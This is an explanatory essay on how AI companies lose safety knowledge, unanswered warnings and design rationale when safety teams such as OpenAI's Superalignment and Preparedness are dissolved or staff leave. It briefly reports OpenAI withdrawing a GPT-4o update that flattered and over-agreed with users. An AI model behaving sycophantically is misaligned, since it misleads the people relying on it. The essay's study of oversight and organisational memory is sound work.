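# Preserving safety warnings and design rationale when AI teams dissolve or staff depart

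## How organisations lose what their safety staff know

A safety team at an AI developer studies what harm the company's models could do and how to prevent it. Some teams test a new model before release for abilities that would help a criminal or a terrorist. Others look for bias in products, or research ways of keeping future systems under human control. The teams go by many names, including safety, alignment, responsible AI, and trust and safety. AI developers have repeatedly dissolved them, merged them into other departments or lost many of their members. When this happens, the company may lose what the members had learned, including warnings that nobody had answered yet. Engineers have long known about this problem, but it is probably worse at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the testing there is new and few outsiders already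 know how to do it.

A team's results are more likely to survive than the reasons behind them, because results usually end up in a report. Whoever builds a test decides which tasks to include, what score should cause alarm and which rival designs to drop. The design rationale consists of the reasons for these choices, the options rejected and the assumptions made. Without it, a successor has a score but little idea what it means. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, describes a field study in which practitioners had kept poor records of how they prepared their data and chose their metrics. This left the evaluation results ambiguous and the model's outputs hard to explain.

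A team also has know-how, such as a sense of which odd results come from a faulty test and how long to keep trying before concluding that a model cannot do a task. It has warnings that nobody has acted on, and promises it has made or received. For example, a product manager may have agreed to delay a launch until the team repeats a test, or the team may have promised an outside expert that it will keep her material confidential.

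Such promises can be weaker than they sound. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and found that these staff had little authority to require anything of product teams. They relied on persuasion, personal relationships and allies in middle management to get changes made. A promise won that way is between two people and may not outlast a change of manager on either side.

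### What it means for an organisation to remember

Organisational memory is what an organisation has learned and can still use in making decisions, whether that knowledge is in people, documents, tools or routines. The standard source is a 1991 article by the management scholars Walsh and Ungson, which more than 300 articles had cited by the time of Anderson and Sun (2010), *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*. Its definition, as quoted in Fiedler and Welpe (2010), *How do organizations remember?*, requires both "stored information from an organization's history" and that people be able to use it in a present decision. A file that nobody can or will consult is therefore not yet memory. Some scholars have objected that organisations cannot remember anything and that the term is only a metaphor. They may be right, but the objection makes little difference here, because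 what matters is whether the people deciding today can use what their predecessors knew.

Walsh and Ungson named five stores of organisational memory. The first is individuals, who remember what happened. The second is culture, the shared way of seeing problems, which may include a team's habit of distrusting scores that look too good. The third is "transformations", the procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as the steps of a safety test. The fourth is structure, meaning roles, such as the post whose holder must approve a release. The fifth is "ecology", the physical workplace, including who sits near whom.

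The list helps to explain why a reorganisation can do damage even when nobody resigns. People still remember what they knew, but their roles have changed and they have been separated from the colleagues they used to consult. Ali and colleagues describe a doctoral student who had three different bosses during a three-month internship at a large technology company. He could not get the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating projects that others had already tried. One intern's experience is weak evidence of how common this is, though several other interviewees also complained of constant reorganisations.

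Standard procedures may help organisations retain knowledge, but apparently only if they lead people to write things down. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at firms with several units in German-speaking Europe, mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. More standardised procedures were associated with better organisational memory, and codification, the practice of putting knowledge into documents and databases, accounted for all of that association. The survey can't establish cause, and codification doesn't guarantee that people write down the useful part. *Contextual Memory Intelligence* (Wedel, 2025) argues that stored files typically preserve decisions without the reasons for them, and that staff rarely reopen the files unless something prompts them to. This argument is conceptual and comes without data.

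Tacit knowledge, an idea that the physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced, is know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) examines one case in detail. For about twenty years, a group in Moscow had reported that vibrating sapphire crystals lose energy extremely slowly. The slower the loss, the higher the quality factor, or Q, and the group had found values up to 4 × 10⁸. Laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

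The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. He came back the next summer, and after another week of work the group measured a Q above 10⁸. By watching him, they had learned to hang the crystal on a very short thread and to do exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours they had been spending on pumping out air before each run. Mostly they had learned to be patient. He kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a reading, while they would have accepted one after a morning of consistent results.

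Nearly every mistake in the sapphire experiment lowers the measured Q, so a clumsy experimenter gets a low value and may accept it as correct. Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities can go wrong in a similar way. A clumsy tester can fail to draw out an ability that the model has, and the resulting low score looks reassuring.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge, and the distinctions matter to anyone planning an exit interview:

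- Concealed knowledge is what an expert keeps back, as a trick of the trade or because a journal has no room for it.
- Mismatched salience means that the expert doesn't realise the newcomer needs telling, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge is what one can point to but not put into words or diagrams.
- Unrecognised knowledge is something the expert does that matters, without knowing that it matters.
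- Uncognizable knowledge resembles the grammar of one's native language, which people use correctly without knowing how.

Asking departing staff to write everything down may recover knowledge they have concealed, if they are willing, but it will not recover knowledge they do not realise they have.

### Four points of loss

Knowledge can drop out of use because nobody wrote it down. Around 1970 Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals contained good instructions, but everyone who worked from them alone failed. The wire from a large capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, which a circuit diagram doesn't show, so people stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had visited a laboratory with a working laser built a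 metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

Knowledge can also be lost when somebody wrote it down but nobody can find it. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) quotes an engineer at a national space research centre: "If no one gives you the link, usually you cannot find it."

A record may be easy to find and still change nothing if nobody has the duty to act on it. The same researchers spoke to an engineer in the car industry whose company had traced several failures to the same root cause but never made fixing it a priority. Staff put the follow-up tasks on a wiki or in an email, but the engineer said, "I don't know if anybody follows up."

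Contracts, secrecy or fear can also stop staff from sharing what they know. Dave, one of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower, and he saw no protection for himself if he did. Others stay silent because they have signed a confidentiality agreement or a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise the company.

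These problems are worth telling apart because fixing one does little for the others. A better search tool doesn't help an employee who is afraid to speak up, and even if she is free to speak, she can't describe a habit she has never noticed.

### Inside a space research centre

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues chose their site because they expected it to be good at learning from mistakes. The centre's flight software department supports about 15 space missions, and its errors can be very expensive. The lead author, a summer intern there, interviewed ten of its engineers by video. The median interview across the study lasted 53 minutes. The researchers had earlier run five pilot interviews at four other organisations, in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, and used them to check whether the findings applied elsewhere.

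Six of the ten engineers described losing knowledge because colleagues come and go. One had joined shortly before her senior colleague left, and "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". Another asked how anyone could train a team that changes every six months. Eight of the ten said documenting lessons was ad hoc and left to the individual, and half said nobody documented them at all.

The records the engineers did write were scattered. One newer member of staff did not know what was in GitLab (a site where programmers store code and track faults), the wiki or the team's chat channel, and what had only come up in a meeting. The wiki had a page for lessons from projects, but many project teams had never added any. The organisation had 150 or 200 pages of guidelines, which included an instruction to document problems, but nobody enforced them.

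In practice, people took their problems to one senior colleague, whom all the engineers named as the person to ask. He also described a questionnaire for reviewing failures, but none of the others mentioned it, and when the interviewer pointed this out he admitted that people did not use it. He recalled a project manager who phoned him in tears because a satellite would not start. He recognised the fault at once, and a fix for it had already existed for three months.

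All ten interviewees said that the same kinds of problem kept recurring. These are recollections from a single department, and six out of ten is the number of people who described such losses, not the rate at which they occur at the centre. The interviewer's supervisors drew up the list of candidates, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors, though they did not help code the interviews. The researchers point out that such ties could bias a study in the employer's favour, which makes the complaints more believable. The study did not measure how many failures better institutional memory would have prevented.

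### What outsiders can see at AI companies

Interviews this frank are hard to get from AI companies. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to recruit 25 participants, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of the 25 refused to be recorded. The wider literature also depends heavily on interviews. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 relied on them, while only three used contextual inquiry, which means watching and questioning people as they work. People can't report lessons they have forgotten, so interviews probably miss a good deal of what organisations lose.

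With that caution, the review shows that documentation has improved. In studies from 2018 to 2022, records of responsible-AI work were often missing, which made it harder for teams to pass knowledge to each other. Documentation has since become more standard, and some practitioners' performance targets now include it. But it is still often unclear who is responsible for documentation, and records fall behind when models change quickly. Most of this evidence concerns fairness, explainability and similar work, so applying it to teams that test for dangerous capabilities involves some guesswork.

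Outsiders can establish that a company closed a team, which members left, what they said in public and what the company published. They usually can't see whether a successor read the old notes, so a claim that an AI company "forgot" something is nearly always an inference. If a test disappears from a company's reports, for example, someone may have dropped it for good reasons, or everyone who remembered it may have left, and outsiders can't tell which.

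In spring 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model and soon withdrew it because the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that some expert testers had warned before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed this against good test scores and favourable signals from users who had tried the model, and decided to launch. The company later called that decision "the wrong call".

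That warning reached the people with the power to decide, and they overruled it, so better records would not have changed the outcome. Giving the testers' judgement more weight might have, and so might a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process lacked. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but had not yet made this work part of the release process. That gap does belong among the points of loss, because the company had relevant knowledge and nobody had the duty to apply it to the launch.

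In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases where a company keeps its ethical oversight on paper but the oversight loses its influence on decisions. The paper relies on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which are better evidence that influence fell than of what the people involved in those decisions knew. The category is still useful because a company that ignores its safety staff needs to give them more authority, and careful note-taking can't substitute for that.

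A rejected warning can later be forgotten. The people who overruled it move on, and their successors inherit the decision without the objection. If circumstances then change, nobody knows to revisit the warning. This can happen within months. One engineer at the space centre described a fault that came back after the team had forgotten a discussion from only five months earlier.

### An invented team

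In this invented example, six people at a frontier developer test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Three work on biology and three on cyber. In eight weeks, the company will move the cyber testers to its security department and two of the biology testers to a research group. The third biology tester, who designed most of the biology tests, has resigned and will leave just before the others move.

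She knows why the team chose its current alarm threshold after trying a stricter one, but she has never written the reason down. Only two people know about the folder that holds the notes on failed versions of the cyber tests. Five months ago she warned in an email that the biology tests probably understate what the model can do when a user makes many attempts. A manager replied that the company would look at it after the launch, which has now happened. The company's lawyers have sent her an exit agreement, which she has not signed. A vice-president has also promised, in conversation, that no model will ship until the team has rerun the cyber tests on the final version. Neither of the two managers about to take over the staff has heard of this promise.

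## What became of the work when AI safety teams were dissolved

Between 2020 and 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI dissolved, shrank or reorganized at least seven teams that worked on AI's risks and social effects. The companies usually said the work would continue in other departments. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies don't publish lists of the projects and warnings a closing team leaves behind.

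Most of the record comes from journalists, and some of their reporting rests on recordings or documents rather than anonymous accounts alone. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, from March 2023, draws on audio of a staff meeting and an internal memo. The Obsolete Newsletter printed the full message in which the head of one OpenAI team told colleagues where its work was going. The evidence about the computing power that OpenAI promised to another team is weaker. It comes mainly from *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which relied on about six anonymous sources.

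| Team and date | Who left or moved | Where the work went, and under whom | What outsiders know of it since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI (2020 to 2021) | Both leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and several other senior staff | Google's research division, under Marian Croak | The disputed research paper is public. The fate of internal advice is unknown. |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society (March 2023) | About 30 people in 2020, about seven from October 2022, then none | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI | Staff and company disagree about the response to a memo on an image generator. |
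| Meta, Responsible AI (November 2023) | Most members moved to other teams | Mainly the generative AI product group | Almost nothing about individual projects |
| OpenAI, Superalignment (May 2024) | Both leaders left, and OpenAI reassigned about 25 others | Research teams, with John Schulman leading alignment until August 2024 | Some similar research continued. OpenAI has not accounted for the promised computing power. |
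| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (October 2024) | Miles Brundage left and the others moved | Economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, some projects to Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff to various teams | OpenAI later closed Mission Alignment too. |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (February 2026) | Seven staff moved, and Joshua Achiam became chief futurist | Other teams at OpenAI | Achiam had left the company by August 2026. |
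| OpenAI, Preparedness (July 2026, disputed) | Dylan Scandinaro stopped leading it but stayed at OpenAI | Separate leaders for each type of risk, under Saachi Jain | OpenAI denies dissolving the team. It slowed a model in August over a cyber threshold. |

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Ethical AI group lost its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru had co-written the paper, which criticized large language models. Platformer reports that Google fired her in 2020, while Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and put Marian Croak, a vice-president, in charge of its responsible-AI research. The paper's argument survived because the paper is public. The group may also have given unpublished advice about Google's own products, but people outside the company cannot tell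 what became of it.

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited the Google case as evidence of the risk that people from marginalised backgrounds take in this work. Some may have been quieter about their own warnings as a result, and a better handover at Google would not have prevented that.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product staff turn the general principles written by a separate Office of Responsible AI into design decisions. One former employee told Platformer that people would read the principles and say they didn't know how they applied, and that "our job was to show them". At its largest, the Ethics and Society team included engineers, designers and philosophers. It published some of its methods, which anyone can still use, including Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagine the harm a product could do.

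In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team's members to other departments. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. One member asked him to reconsider. He refused, but said that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, and that more of its work would move into product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

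The staff who moved to other parts of the company in October presumably took much of their know-how with them. The departure of the last seven may have been a greater loss per person, because they had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's whole product range. That work was recent, and few others probably knew it well.

Microsoft replied that for six years it had been adding people to its product teams and Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its principles. Fortune (2023) pointed out that layoffs were then common at large technology companies and that arguably redundant roles were an obvious target. Microsoft may well have had more people working on safety overall than before, but that doesn't show whether any of them received the closed team's unresolved concerns.

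One of those concerns is on record in a 2022 memo the team wrote about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team expected the tool to harm artists' livelihoods and Microsoft's reputation. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made. Its suggestions included blocking prompts that named living artists and building a marketplace that would sell an artist's work when someone searched for that artist's name.

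Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a few test countries anyway. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible-AI team. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes but not those two. The public record has no reply to each suggestion with a reason and a name, so an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft considered and rejected the suggestions or never considered them.

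In its memo, the Microsoft team had written that few artists had probably agreed to let developers train AI on their work. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of another image generator, and accused it of using more than 12 million of Getty's images. Microsoft closed the team a month later, though it would have had the most reason to revisit the memo.

Meta's reorganization left much less of a public record, and nobody outside the company can trace what happened to a particular test or warning. In November 2023 Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into its generative AI product group and some members into AI infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) lists Meta with Google and OpenAI as companies that scattered such teams and defended this as a way to spread safety work through the company, though critics prefer a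 dedicated team.

### Superalignment and the promised 20%

OpenAI started its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human at this kind of research, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike said that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). When OpenAI closed Superalignment ten months after starting it, it therefore also dispersed much of the earlier team.

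When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it also promised compute, the processing power of the chips that train and run AI models. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over four years. "To date" limited the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's compute whenever it acquired more chips. The South China Morning Post left "to date" out of its report, and its readers could easily have taken the promise to cover a fifth of everything OpenAI would secure in the next four years.

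The compute was also for the problem rather than specifically for the new team, which was only the "chief basic research bet" on solving it. Leike and Sutskever expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI could in principle count other teams' work towards the 20%. But the same announcement's opening lines suggest the compute was for the new team, because they present the team and the 20% as a single effort.

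Then there was the schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the amount, and gave examples of what the promise might mean. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure). In its first year the team would have been due:

- 20,000 chips, if the promise meant 20% in each of the four years
- 5,000 chips, if it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%
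- 1,000 or 2,000 chips, if it meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI therefore broke its promise under the first reading, but the reports don't show whether it did under the other two, because nobody gave the share the team did receive and more than three of the four years remained. The headline claim that OpenAI "never delivered" slightly overstates the evidence. But the vagueness of the promise doesn't excuse OpenAI, which wrote it and could have defined it.

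The sources also said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but that OpenAI routinely refused the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Five sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Another source said the problem had existed from the start.

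Sutskever stopped directing the team after he voted to fire Altman. According to the sources, he had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's compute. OpenAI had promised that compute publicly and in writing, but the team's access to it still seems to have depended on his position.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. They knew the team's work and may have shared its grievances. Leike's signed complaint that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" supports their general claim but not the amounts they gave. The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how much compute it has used on the problem or who became responsible for the promise when the team closed.

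In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, and that paper is still available. After the closure, OpenAI told Axios that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Schulman, another cofounder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic, a rival developer, in August 2024.

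Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, gave the best available headcount. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his estimate that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo also said that some of them had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. His figures are one former employee's estimate, and they cover more than the Superalignment team. If they are roughly right, OpenAI had lost nearly half of these specialists but still employed enough to continue some lines of research.

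Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee less than ten days after the team was dissolved, and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Such a committee can recommend experiments, but it can't replace the people who know how to run them. Five of the original members were senior staff, and by April 2025 three of them had left OpenAI or changed jobs.

### From AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment

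Brundage advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team. His departure message, printed in The Obsolete Newsletter, is the fullest public account of a handover in any of the seven cases. He wrote that the economic researchers would work under Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and that the other members would move to several teams. He was also working closely with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building. Brundage offered to meet colleagues before he left, and Friday was his last day on the company's chat system.

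According to Data Phoenix, the Mission Alignment team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to staff and the public and to help keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. Despite its name, it was not a technical research team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up this team as well. Achiam became chief futurist, a new post for studying how AI will change the world, and by August he had left.

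A project that Brundage handed to Achiam in October 2024 would thus have needed another owner within about sixteen months, if it was still running. Those that continued may be well managed, but the projects' names are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check. Brundage also wrote that he had told executives and the board a fair amount about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were, but that advice is not public either.

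OpenAI was losing people steadily even without closing teams. Brundage co-wrote four papers in 2019 and 2020 that the newsletter reviewed. According to its count, 29 of the people who wrote them worked at OpenAI when the papers came out, and only five were still there in October 2024. The count may include some people twice, and some turnover is expected over five years at a young company. But a researcher at OpenAI who wanted to know why the early policy papers took the positions they did would have had few colleagues left to ask.

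### Did OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team?

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The team also designed safeguards. Its work followed the Preparedness Framework, a public document on how the company tracks and guards against such dangers.

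The team's leaders changed often. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024 without announcing it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI three weeks earlier. The next publicly known head, Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months. All three men stayed at the company when they left the role, so their successors could have asked them questions.

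When Candela stepped down, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had already spread preparedness work across several teams. A Safety Advisory Group led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, had taken over governance. Its leaders would serve one-year terms, which the company said would balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh views. Replacing the leader every year is an odd way to preserve continuity unless the other members stay longer.

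A former employee told the newsletter that OpenAI's safety procedures were "very siloed". Even while working there, the employee "could never really tell what we had promised", whether OpenAI had done it or who was working on it. This is one person's memory, but if it is accurate, some staff could not get reliable information about the company's commitments even before anyone left.

OpenAI published a second version of the framework that same month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, was glad to see an update but noticed that the company had dropped a commitment to test versions of its models that it had trained further to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering. Adler could spot the change because both versions were public, but he couldn't tell from them whether the people who dropped the commitment knew why their predecessors had made it.

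In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. This was the second such merger in less than two years, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Jain became interim head. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given areas such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams.

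An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and described research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier story and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the top post. TNW kept the original text of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) below a notice of the denial. Its editors admitted that they should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

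Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, and that Scandinaro no longer heads it and now studies the implications of AI that can improve itself. They disagree about whether the leaders and their staff still make up a team. Either way, this was a reorganisation in which a duty passed from one person to others, and somebody needed to hand over Scandinaro's open questions.

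The loss in July was probably smaller than the first reports implied, because Jain oversees all the areas and OpenAI had been describing the work as spread across teams since April 2025. TNW argued that no single team now had a complete view, which may still be true. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, which summarised the Financial Times story, quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the "deeper integration" of research, safety and security with model development. He may have meant the July merger as much as this team.

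There is also some evidence that the work survived. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a threshold the company called critical. So someone must have tested the model, compared the result with the threshold and had the authority to act on it. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the tests may have begun while Scandinaro was still in charge. Even so, the slowdown is better evidence about the state of the work than any argument about the team's name.

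### Did the companies lose what the teams knew?

Academic evidence on this question is thinner than its frequent citation suggests. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning but did not focus on responsible AI. The direct evidence of lost knowledge comes from one person, the intern who had three bosses. He blamed an engineering culture in which managers reorganize staff the way they test a website, making small changes whenever some metric might improve.

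Ali and colleagues were more tentative about lost contacts. They reasoned that reorganisations could break up the relationships ethics staff depended on, but they quoted nobody to whom this had happened. The inference is plausible, and a small check they made gives it some support. They wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Where so few product managers know that such a team exists, its members would find it hard to replace the contacts they lose.

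No public case shows that any of the seven closures destroyed knowledge. Evidence of that would be, for example, a later group repeating a failed experiment because nobody remembered the first attempt, or a threshold that nobody could explain any more. The closest cases are the Microsoft memo and OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, but neither is really a case of forgetting. Microsoft said it acted on the memo, so people there had read it, and the exact terms of OpenAI's promise may never have been set. The evidence better supports the complaint that these companies left it unclear who was responsible for responding.

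Some of the work that leaves a company continues elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 and said that his new team would work on ways for AI to help people supervise other AI, on weaker models guiding stronger ones, and on automated alignment research, all of which had been central to the Superalignment programme. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI until November 2024, joined Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and Schulman moved there after about six months at Anthropic. People also move to OpenAI, which hired Scandinaro from Anthropic.

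So the field may have lost little of the general skill, and it may even have gained if the people who left found more support elsewhere. Goldman notes that researchers who worked on AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's models, including ways to stop them from writing malware. The organizations that employ such researchers benefit, and others do too if the researchers publish their work.

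Knowledge about one company's models and decisions is harder to replace. It includes unpublished failures, the reasons for a threshold and objections to a launch. People who leave usually owe their old employer confidentiality, and their new employer can't act on a warning about another company's product. Anthropic can continue the research that Leike began at OpenAI, but it can't tell OpenAI's current staff why a test from 2024 gave a strange result.

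## Writing down why a safety decision was made

The invented team's software for the biology test raises an alarm when a model answers at least 60% of the questions correctly. The team had first set the threshold at 75%. Someone who inherits the test can find the 60% threshold in the code and see that the latest model scored, say, 54%, but can't tell from those numbers why the team dropped 75% or whether 54% is comfortably low.

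The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, are even less help. They determine what the model does, but nobody can work out from them why its developers chose one training method over another. A successor could check old results to see which models would not have triggered an alarm at 75%, but she still wouldn't know which of those results the team had considered dangerous.

Researchers including Stefik, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, interviewed designers of heating and ventilation systems and recorded them writing and using design documents. People using the documents frequently looked for the reasons behind a decision, but these were often missing.

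### How much a document can preserve

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the understanding in the programmers' heads, and that everything they write down is secondary. Someone with this understanding, which he called a theory, can do the work, explain it and answer questions about it, including questions about changes that nobody has yet proposed.

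His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer, and contracted with group A for full documentation and personal advice. Several of the major plans that group B submitted for review ignored facilities the compiler already had, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed its simplicity. Group A's members saw this at once and suggested easy solutions within the existing structure.

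The documentation had discussed those facilities at length. Group B was highly motivated and had this documentation, but didn't recognise that it applied to their problem, so more documentation would probably not have helped. Other programmers later took over the compiler without advice from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it useless.

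Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it dissolves, even if it keeps running and giving useful results. The death becomes visible when the program needs changes that nobody can make intelligently. A safety test can presumably die in the same way. It will keep producing scores after its authors leave, and the trouble will start when someone has to adapt it to a new kind of model.

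He thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and preferred to let a new team solve the problem afresh. That claim goes further than his evidence, which consists of two cases he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. It also depends on his view that understanding a program means recognising similarities that nobody can put into rules. Group B did build the compiler it wanted, using the documents and the advice together.

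A year later Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, expected more from documents. They accepted that no real software project proceeds rationally, because customers don't know exactly what they want, programmers discover facts halfway through and have to backtrack, and people reuse favourite ideas whether or not they fit. They advised faking a rational process by writing the documents it would have produced. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a polished proof without the tortured route that led to it.

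Parnas and Clements did keep one part of the messy history, recording every alternative they had considered and rejected, and their reasons for both. When they lacked a piece of information, they noted the gap where the information belonged. They cited a 1978 requirements document for the software of the A-7E, an American military aircraft. Testers were still using the document years later to choose their tests. It came from a demonstration project run by enthusiasts, so it is evidence that a careful record can stay useful, but not that most do.

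The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A successor can learn from a document why the alarm is set at 60%, but she probably can't acquire the tester's tacit knowledge that way.

Faking can be dangerous in safety work, however. If the team really chose 60% because a launch was two days away, a tidy technical argument written afterwards would lead its successors to trust the number too much. A reconstructed record should include the embarrassing reasons, and its author should mark what she is writing from memory.

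### Three notations

*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) credits the design theorist Horst Rittel as the first to call for systematic records of the reasons for a design. Rittel believed that design problems have no objective end point and that designers settle their disagreements by judgement and politics, so he wanted a record of the debate. In 1970 he and Werner Kunz described the issue-based information system (IBIS), which was a method for setting out arguments rather than software, despite its name.

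To see how it works, suppose that human specialists average 75% on the biology test. Suppose also that one model scored 62% in the routine test, but 77% after an expert had spent two weeks improving the prompts. The team would then proceed as follows:

1. Someone raises an issue, which is a question: at what score should the alarm go off?
2. Members propose positions, which are possible answers. One proposes 75%, the specialists' level, and another proposes 60%.
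3. They add arguments. Against 75%, someone points out that the routine test understated what the model could do by 15 points. Someone else attacks that argument, because the figure comes from a single model.
4. The team chooses a position and records it as the resolution.
5. Members link the issue to related ones, such as who should investigate an alarm.

IBIS is good at preserving disagreement, including rejected objections. Rittel used it on large planning projects, including some for the United Nations and the West German government. But it takes a lot of work to use. *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*, by Dutoit, McCall and colleagues, also reports that many users have complained that IBIS does little to help a group agree.

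Rittel also left out questions that nobody disputed. This is a serious omission for a safety test, because a successor is least likely to hear about the assumptions that everybody shares. A later version of IBIS included undisputed questions and broke each issue into the smaller ones its answer depended on. A typical project then had 200 to 400 issues, compared with 30 to 50 in Rittel's version.

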